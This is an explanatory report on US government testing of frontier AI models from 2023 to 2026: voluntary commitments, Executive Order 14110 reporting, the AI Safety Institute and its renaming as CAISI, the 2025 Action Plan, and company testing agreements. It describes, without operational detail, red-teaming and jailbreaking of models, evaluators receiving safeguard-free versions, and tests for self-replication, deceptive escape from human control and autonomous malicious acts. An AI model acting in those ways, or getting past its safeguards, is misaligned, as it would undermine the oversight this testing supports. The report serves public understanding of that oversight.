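# Government testing of frontier AI models under the second Trump administration

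## How the US government began testing AI models

Developers of frontier AI models voluntarily give US government evaluators access to their most capable systems, often before release. The evaluators look for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the developers' safeguards. The practice developed in 2023 and 2024 under President Joe Biden, mainly inside the Department of Commerce, without a law from Congress requiring it.

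### Frontier models and what a test measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a directive to federal agencies, similarly defines it as a general-purpose system close to the best performance on public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) or similar assessments. The term is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model once rivals overtake it. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were frontier models in the summer of 2023 but are now far behind.

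A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or safeguards before its release. Ability tests measure what the model could do for someone who wants to cause harm, such as find an unknown flaw in a widely used program and write code to exploit it, or guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Safeguards are the training and filters that developers use to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Evaluators test them by trying to get past them with arguments or tricks. Much of this work is called red-teaming because the testers act as attackers.

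A model can do well on tests of its safeguards and still have dangerous abilities. If it could help with a biological weapon but reliably refuses, it is safe only while the refusals hold, and someone who steals its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers) may be able to train the refusals away. Biden's officials treated abilities and safeguards separately. Under the executive order he signed in 2023, a model with dangerous abilities counted as potentially dangerous whatever its safeguards. Under the 2024 memorandum, the Department of Energy was to test models without significant changes and also, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out more ability.

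Companies run tests of both kinds themselves. One reason for the government to test models too is that some tests require secret information. Anyone who grades a model's answers about nuclear weapon design has to know the right answers, and much of that knowledge is "restricted data", which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects from disclosure. In the memorandum, the White House therefore assigned the nuclear tests to the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration was to build facilities that could run tests using restricted data and classified information about threats. It assigned classified cyber tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, which was to measure how much a misused model could speed up an attack. This is easier to judge with inside knowledge of how attackers already work.

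These plans were less advanced in biology and chemistry. The White House ordered a pilot project at the Department of Energy and a roadmap towards classified tests, including precautions to prevent the tests from being mistaken for weapons development. Unclassified testing in those fields stayed with the Commerce Department. Because this testing uses no secret information, its value depends on the testers' skill and how much access the company gives them.

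### What a president can order

Biden set up most of this by executive order, a written directive from the president that usually goes to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention executive orders. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. A president can therefore direct a federal department immediately, but he usually needs a statute that already allows it to impose a new duty on a private company. Courts can review whether he had the power he relied on.

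An executive order on AI testing also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and a later president can repeal it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of an order that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

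Two parts of the Department of Commerce handled the work on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years, was responsible for the guidance and, later, the voluntary testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys industries that matter to national defence, handled the compulsory reporting.

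### The White House commitments of July 2023

Biden's first step, on 21 July 2023, was to announce voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment in that day's White House fact sheet, archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), was to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

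The full text of the July promises, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), goes into more detail. For every major public release within scope, the companies undertook to study how the model might:

- lower the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- help to find and exploit flaws in software;
- control physical systems through the tools connected to it;
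- copy itself;
- cause social harms such as discrimination.

They also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had run, but they could withhold details of dangerous abilities if publishing those details would be irresponsible.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything on the market in July 2023, so they excluded the products people were already using. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The document contains no penalty and no procedure for checking whether a company has kept its promises.

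It also gives no role to government testers. The companies were to design the testing, and the outside testers were to be "independent domain experts". The companies and governments were to share information about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The White House described the package as a first step towards binding obligations.

### Executive Order 14110 and compulsory reporting

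Three months later, on 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order covered subjects ranging from civil rights to immigration, and only a small part of it dealt with testing. Biden told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming and to help provide environments in which developers could test. He also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models".

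Biden's order defined that term as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights) and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyber attacks; and escaping human control through deception.

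Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests and any steps taken in response. Until NIST finished its guidelines, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

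Developers cannot know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order also needed a threshold they could calculate in advance. Biden set one based on computing power, to apply until Commerce devised a better one. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and met certain conditions on location and networking. A cluster of that size would reach the main threshold in about eleven and a half days (10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds) if it ran nonstop at its theoretical maximum, but real clusters run below that and would take longer.

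Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. Biden's order set the computing threshold for reporting high, aiming at the next generation of models. When BIS proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) almost a year later, it wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters.

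Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel these reports. The law lets the president take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence, and obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the industrial base. Presidents have used the Act routinely, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) pointed out; Donald Trump used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to restrict medical exports and increase production of scarce supplies.

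BIS had to justify applying the Act to safety tests, and its proposed rule gave two reasons. Makers of military aircraft, satellites and cyber defence software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know whether the models are reliable and secure enough for such uses. The government must also prepare the defence industry for enemies who use AI to develop weapons. The first reason follows closely from a law about defence supplies, while the second is less directly related. A model's ability to help a terrorist make a pathogen is plainly a matter of national security, but BIS had to connect it to the industrial base. It argued that the test results would show whether the government needed to invest in countermeasures or in protection against theft and misuse.

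BIS sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share vital information with Commerce, "especially AI safety test results". A rule proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to tell BIS each quarter about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days. Companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. The answers would have been confidential, so the public would not have learned the results. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025,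 according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, while the rule was still a proposal.

These requirements covered only information. A company above the threshold had to tell the government the results of its own tests, but it did not have to give government testers access to the model, or delay or cancel a release because of a bad result.

### The AI Safety Institute and the first agreements

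The government gained access to the models themselves through voluntary arrangements. In the same week as the executive order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute was to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and to develop standards for testing. Commerce timed the announcement to coincide with an international AI safety summit in Britain and promised to cooperate with the British government's own AI Safety Institute. The department created the American institute without a dedicated statute. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the executive order at the White House. Within a year of the order, the department had gathered a consortium of about 280 members to work on AI safety.

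On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry, and Kelly described them as "just the start". Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to measure the models' abilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

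The companies had promised in July 2023 to bring in outside experts, and since January 2024 they had been required to report their own results, but neither measure had given federal evaluators access to an unreleased model. Two of the seven original signatories now agreed to provide that access, although no law required them to.

Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 made the institute the main point of contact between AI developers and the government for voluntary testing before and after release. The institute had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two unreleased frontier models, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to carry out malicious acts without human direction. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified cyber tests, and the Department of Energy had the same time to seek to develop nuclear ones. Any agency that tested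 a model had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

The order to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". If the institute or another agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and include any recommendations for reducing the risk. The White House did not give the institute power to make the developer follow them.

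## What the Trump administration dropped and what it kept

When Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, frontier AI developers had few federal duties specific to AI. The main one was to send the Commerce Department information about large training runs, computing clusters and safety tests. The new administration ended that duty, abandoned plans for further ones and told agencies to remove anything else that might slow the industry. It kept government testing, which companies had agreed to voluntarily, and justified it on grounds of national security.

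### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation.

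The repeal cancelled the president's instruction to collect the reports but left the underlying law in place. The Defense Production Act still lets a president demand information from companies. BIS explained in the Federal Register that its power to use the Act comes from an older order, Executive Order 13603. Trump or a successor could therefore bring back the survey without asking Congress.

The Trump administration revoked the Biden order that BIS's proposal for quarterly reports was meant to carry out. The order also required Commerce to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyber attacks.

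Three days after the repeal, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required three senior White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or cancel anything that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions until they had done so. The officials also had 180 days to write an action plan.

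This second order, Order 14179, describes Biden's order as already revoked, though some accounts date the repeal to Order 14179 itself. Trump did the same in a December 2025 order on state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says he revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" under Order 14179. Order 14179 does not mention testing models or the AI Safety Institute, so the institute's future depended on whether officials saw its work as an obstacle to American dominance.

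The administration also dropped an export rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which was about to take effect, and would not enforce it. At the same time, BIS tightened other controls on advanced chips.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the subject of an earlier summit, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building things such as power plants and chip factories.

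Vance argued against regulation partly on the grounds of competition between companies. In his speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the firms that already lead the market. He cited the European Union's data protection law, saying that smaller firms face endless legal costs or risk huge fines under it, so some block European users. Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement.

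Vance said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", according to Hodges (2025), *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a favourable commentary. He was most specific about foreign governments. He said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and spy services, and that the administration would "block such efforts full stop", according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. The speech changed no rule or agreement, but it left room for government testing aimed at such threats.

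### From Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

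This describes the institute poorly, since it had no power to regulate anyone. Lutnick also promised that CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". The next day, Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School wrote that he found the language "somewhat contradictory", since Lutnick wanted companies to meet national security standards without being limited by them. Carvao still saw a continuing commitment to standards (Carvao, 2025).

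The list of tasks that followed was more concrete. CAISI was to:

- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security;
- concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assess the abilities of American and rival countries' systems, and look for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour in the rivals' systems;
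- help to develop voluntary standards;
- resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The centre stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main government contact for testing. Much of this continued Biden's policy, since his October 2024 memorandum had already given the institute a similar role in voluntary testing. The work on rival countries' systems and the resistance to foreign regulation gave the centre a more openly competitive role.

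Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, described the reorganisation as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A month after the announcement, Carvao argued that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Commerce's announcement gives some support to both views. The tests continued, but Lutnick's reasons for government testing had more to do with national power. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce pointed out that Britain had similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

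### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered. In the plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration aimed to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". It directed agencies to identify rules that unnecessarily held back AI and to revise or repeal them. It also called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not rest on theories of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". Deregulation could therefore mean enforcing a general law less strictly, even where no AI-specific duty existed.

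The same plan has a section on keeping the government "at the forefront" of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It argues that because the United States leads in AI, dangerous abilities are likely to appear in American models first, so testing those models can show the government what its adversaries will soon have.

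The plan recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", alongside agencies with expertise in weapons and cyber risks. CAISI and the security agencies should keep their tests up to date, and federal agencies should recruit leading AI researchers to run them. The plan also asks CAISI to hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share what they have learned about building tests. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and proposes a research programme on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and on keeping AI systems under control.

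Political objections to Biden's AI policy also shaped the plan. It called for NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity programmes from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The federal government would buy large language models only from developers who ensured that their systems were objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". CAISI would test Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The government therefore remained interested in what models say about politics, but it changed which models it would examine and what it would look for.

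The plan was stricter than Biden's order on synthetic DNA, whose makers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Biden's order required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screened, and suggested that a supplier's own declaration could serve as proof. Trump's plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The Wilson Center's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), found no new government-wide requirement of this kind by 27 August 2026.

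The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies. It placed no duty on AI companies and could not guarantee that agencies would act. The Wilson Center judged that the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. The center could not verify progress on 33 from public records.

### What had changed by the end of 2025

The table compares the position just before Trump took office with the position in December 2025. Several entries in the Biden column are plans or proposals that never took effect.

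| Subject | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Compulsory reports on current and planned runs above 10^26 operations; quarterly reporting still a proposal | No federal reporting duty |
| Computing clusters | Compulsory reports on large clusters, including their location and total power | No federal reporting duty |
| Companies' own test results | Compulsory reports for models above the threshold | Voluntary sharing |
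| Government testing | Voluntary, through the AI Safety Institute's agreements | Voluntary, through CAISI's agreements |
| Risks tested | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and malicious acts without human direction; NIST guidance also dealt with bias and misinformation | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyber, biological and chemical ones; the Action Plan adds radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and tells NIST to cut references to misinformation and diversity |
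| Foreign models and developers | Planned rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs | CAISI to test rivals' models for their abilities, hidden flaws and, in China's case, political censorship |

The largest legal change was the loss of compulsory reporting. Under both presidents a company could decline to let the government test its model.

### The administration's case

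The administration argued first that regulation would hold back innovation and protect large companies from smaller rivals. This was a weak objection to the reporting duty as it stood. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were over the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that quarterly reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. The startups and graduate students Vance promised to protect were far below the thresholds.

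The argument is stronger as a warning about what might have followed. The Action Plan said Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and the order itself contains evidence for this. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help with weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. BIS also expected the reporting rule to cover more companies as the technology advanced, although it could raise the thresholds to limit the number. Someone who thinks early rules tend to grow could reasonably oppose even a light reporting duty.

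Some critics of Biden's order also thought he had exceeded his powers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden had stretched it into a tool for regulating AI. BIS's best answer was that the Act provides for industrial studies and defines national defence to include homeland security. That justifies a survey of the industry better than it justifies a permanent system of safety reports.

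The administration's second main reason was competition with China. If American companies lose time to paperwork and Chinese companies do not, the United States could lose its lead. But the reports Biden required also covered how companies protected their model weights, and a foreign government that steals the weights gets the model without paying to develop it. The Action Plan instead called for developers to work voluntarily with the Defense and Homeland Security departments and CAISI to protect AI from hackers and insiders. Companies might be more candid in these discussions than on a compulsory form, but those with poor security can decline to take part.

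There was also little proof that reporting had made anyone safer. The companies' answers were confidential, so outsiders could not check whether they had been useful. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds to decide which models to cover. Defenders of the reporting duty could reply that it had lasted only about a year and that its threshold was above virtually every model then in use. That trial was too short to confirm or refute the Bureau of Industry and Security's expectation that the information would be "vital" for making models reliable, resistant to cyber attack and hard to misuse.

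### The critics' case

Critics worried mainly about the loss of information. A testing agreement covers only companies that sign it, and evaluators can test only the models they receive. Compulsory reporting had covered every company above the threshold, including training runs that had not yet begun. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called for developers to share more information with the government. It also wanted officials to plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary methods failed (CNAS, 2025).

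The problem is greatest for models that companies use internally before release, or never release. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *After Mythos* warned in 2026 that such models are often more capable than public ones and that testing of them is "voluntary and uneven".

The best argument for this choice is that the administration kept testing, the more informative tool. Under Biden's order, companies reported their own results, whereas government testers with access to a model can run their own experiments and may find problems the company missed. That makes testing valuable, but testing does not replace advance notice of a training run the government knows nothing about. In June 2026 the administration asked companies for early access to some new models, a step CIO Dive called a "striking about-face".

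Critics also objected that the government now defined AI risk too narrowly. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, contrasted Trump's plan with Biden's emphasis on oversight and preventing bias, and saw the changes to NIST's framework as a response to right-wing criticism of AI safety work. Supporters could answer that a small testing centre should concentrate on severe dangers it can measure. Outside the administration, the free-market R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* endorsed the emphasis on evaluating frontier models, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) welcomed the plan's proposals on evaluation and interpretability.

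The cuts concerning misinformation and diversity affected NIST's general guidance more than its tests of frontier models, which already centred on weapons and cyber attacks under Biden's 2024 memorandum. Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks" also leaves out two risks that bear more directly on those tests, though their omission has drawn less notice. Biden's reporting duty covered tests of self-replication, and his memorandum called for tests of malicious acts without human direction. CAISI can still test for both, because the words "such as" show that Lutnick's list is not exhaustive.

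## What companies and the government agree to in a testing agreement

In a testing agreement, a company voluntarily agrees to give CAISI access to its AI models. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. CAISI kept them after changing its name, and it made agreements with three more companies in the spring of 2026.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government can evaluate the companies' models before and after public release and carry out related research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That total includes evaluations done after release, so the number done before release is lower, though the exact figure is unclear.

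NIST added that CAISI had "renegotiated" its earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Neither NIST nor the spokesperson said which clauses had changed, but the stated aims give some idea. The 2024 memoranda dealt with safety risks, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024), while in 2026 NIST wrote about national security risks and about understanding "the state of international AI competition". The agreements still centered on government access to models before and after release.

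The Action Plan had already recommended in July 2025 that CAISI test frontier models in partnership with their developers. Axios called the new agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation, which is true of the administration's tone. It was a bigger departure for the White House to consider an executive order on clearing new models before release, which the press reported the day before the agreements were announced.

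### Legal form and published terms

The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are memoranda of understanding, which normally record what two parties intend to do, without the enforceable duties of a contract. NIST's March 2026 slides for its outside advisers list two terms besides access to models (NIST, 2026). CAISI shares its results confidentially, to improve safeguards and testing methods. It also gets a waiver of the company's terms of service so that its staff can "jailbreak" a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) and look for security flaws, which could get an ordinary customer's account closed.

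CAISI uses a different type of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), with research organisations such as RAND and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CAISI gets private benchmarks and data through these agreements rather than unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computation between organisations.

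NIST did not state the legal form of the three agreements it announced in May. They are probably memoranda as well, since NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026) refer to CAISI's "unique agreements (MOUs)" with top developers. The March slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", at a time when CAISI had announced agreements with only two AI companies. UK AISI is the British AI Security Institute, and GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Counting both along with the two companies would give four memoranda, not three, so all three may be with companies, one of which had signed without an announcement.

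The text of the agreements does not appear to be public. What outsiders know comes from announcements, slides and the companies' blog posts, and these leave out some basic terms:

- how long before release a company must offer a model;
- how much time the testers get;
- who may keep a copy of the model or the results;
- how either side can withdraw.

The Commerce Department also took down its own announcement within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's website. NIST had published the same announcement, and in late June the press still treated the agreements as in force.

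### From the company's offer to the test

An evaluation begins when a company offers access, which can happen well before a model is finished. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says US and UK government testers had access "at various stages of model development". Testing can also continue after release. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team used the early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version.

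CAISI can then bring in other agencies through a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The AI Safety Institute set it up on 20 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and CAISI still chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members:

- the Defense Department, with the NSA;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
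- Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The task force's members contribute experts and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint red-teaming. The subjects they cover include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than ten agencies, so it is one of the parts of Biden's system that grew under Trump.

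A company therefore deals with one office instead of ten, and its agreement with a scientific agency can also give intelligence and security officials access to its model. According to NIST's minutes, it provides the infrastructure for the NSA and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to probe models for particular weaknesses.

### Why evaluators ask for a model without safeguards

Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. They do this because evaluators learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a request.

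Suppose evaluators ask a model 100 questions about dangerous biology. It refuses 60 and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly, so it scores 30%. If it had tried every question, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 90%. The developer then supplies a version that does not refuse, and it answers 80 correctly. The evaluators now know that the first score was low because the safeguards blocked questions the model could answer.

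The second score shows roughly what someone could get from the model after stealing its weights or finding a reliable way past its safeguards, not what an ordinary user could get from the released product. It may be too low, because a more skilled tester or further training might get more out of the model, and a version with safeguards reduced but not removed may still refuse some questions.

Evaluators need safeguards switched on to test how well they work, but it helps to be able to switch off some parts at a time. For example, OpenAI says it gave the British institute model versions without certain guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access allowed the testers to find weaknesses that would have been much harder for an outside attacker to reach.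 NIST has not described CAISI's access in comparable detail.

A version of a model without safeguards would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it, so companies have reason to care where it is tested. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which evaluators need for questions based on secret information, but company staff may then need security clearances to see exactly what the model got right. The NSA's classified cyber benchmark, which Trump ordered in June 2026, is a separate programme.

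### What happens to the findings

CAISI reports its findings to the company in confidence, and the company decides what to change. When CAISI found attacks that worked on ChatGPT Agent, it reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testing safeguards can take many rounds. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI's staff met the British testers about once a week, strengthened the safeguards and had them tested again.

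The task force also aims to pass the findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space", according to the March slides. This could help officials prepare defences against attacks that a new model makes easier. NIST has not said whether the agreements limit what else the agencies may do with the information. A company might reasonably want such a limit, because a detailed account of how to defeat its safeguards would be useful to an attacker, and because some of the agencies that receive it also carry out cyber operations.

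The public learns less about the testing than the government and the companies do. When CAISI announced in September 2025 that it had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details of the improvements. Those posts are informative, but a company chooses which fixes to write about and need not mention advice it rejected.

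### What each side gains

The companies gain expertise they cannot easily hire. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge "uniquely held" by government testers and the agencies they work with. Microsoft and NIST also plan to develop shared data sets and procedures for attacking AI systems in a systematic, repeatable way. A company may use these in its own tests long after a model's release. Companies also have a commercial interest in being able to tell customers that the government has examined their products, and Microsoft's post mentions building public trust several times.

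Microsoft signed an agreement with the British institute on the same day. It includes research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, which Microsoft doesn't mention when describing its American agreement. The difference fits the Trump administration's focus on national security, but Microsoft's post is a summary and may leave things out.

The government learns early what American models can do, which helps it judge how far ahead of Chinese models they are. It can also prepare for new kinds of attack and persuade companies to fix problems before many people use a model. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements".

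### What the government cannot require

The agreements, as publicly described, do not give CAISI the power to demand a model, delay a release or order a repair. CAISI also had no law of its own to rely on. It still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it.

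If CAISI found, a week before a planned launch, that a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it could tell the company and warn other agencies. The company could then postpone the launch, strengthen its safeguards or release the model on schedule. Officials could press it to wait or look for a law that applies, but the testing agreement would not stop the release. A company may still find it hard to refuse a government that regulates it and buys from it, a problem covered in the section on voluntary and compulsory testing.

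### Meta, Amazon and others

By late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal review. Tom's Hardware had written in May that every major American frontier laboratory was taking part, which was true only if Meta was excluded. On 24 June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the administration had been emailing Meta to ask for access to its most capable models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) suggested the same day that a deal was close.

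It is unclear whether Meta later signed a testing agreement with CAISI. It did accept the August framework, a separate voluntary scheme that the White House drew up under Trump's June order. Fortune (2026) lists Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia among the companies at the White House meeting where those present agreed to the framework. The White House had still not released the framework's text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies that accept it must also give CAISI the access that the five earlier signatories provide.

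No testing agreement with Amazon or Nvidia is publicly known either. Amazon also stayed out of the September accord, a set of commitments that other AI companies signed with Trump. Microsoft did not sign the accord either, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), although the company had signed a testing agreement in May. Signing one of these documents is therefore poor evidence that a company has accepted another.

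### Licences, audits and procurement tests

Under a testing agreement, CAISI has no power to approve or reject a model, although people sometimes describe government testing as a form of approval. It would therefore be wrong for a company to call a model "government approved" because CAISI has tested it. Approval before release would require a licensing system, under which a developer would need the government's permission to release a frontier model lawfully, and a refusal would keep the model off the market. The review that the White House was reportedly considering in early May might have worked this way if it had become compulsory.

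An audit checks a company's conduct or controls against a standard. An auditor might check whether a developer restricts access to its model weights as it has promised, while CAISI's testers examine what the model can do and how easily they can get past its safeguards. A company with excellent controls may still have a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said in December 2026 that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors will work for the companies, whereas CAISI's testers work for the government.

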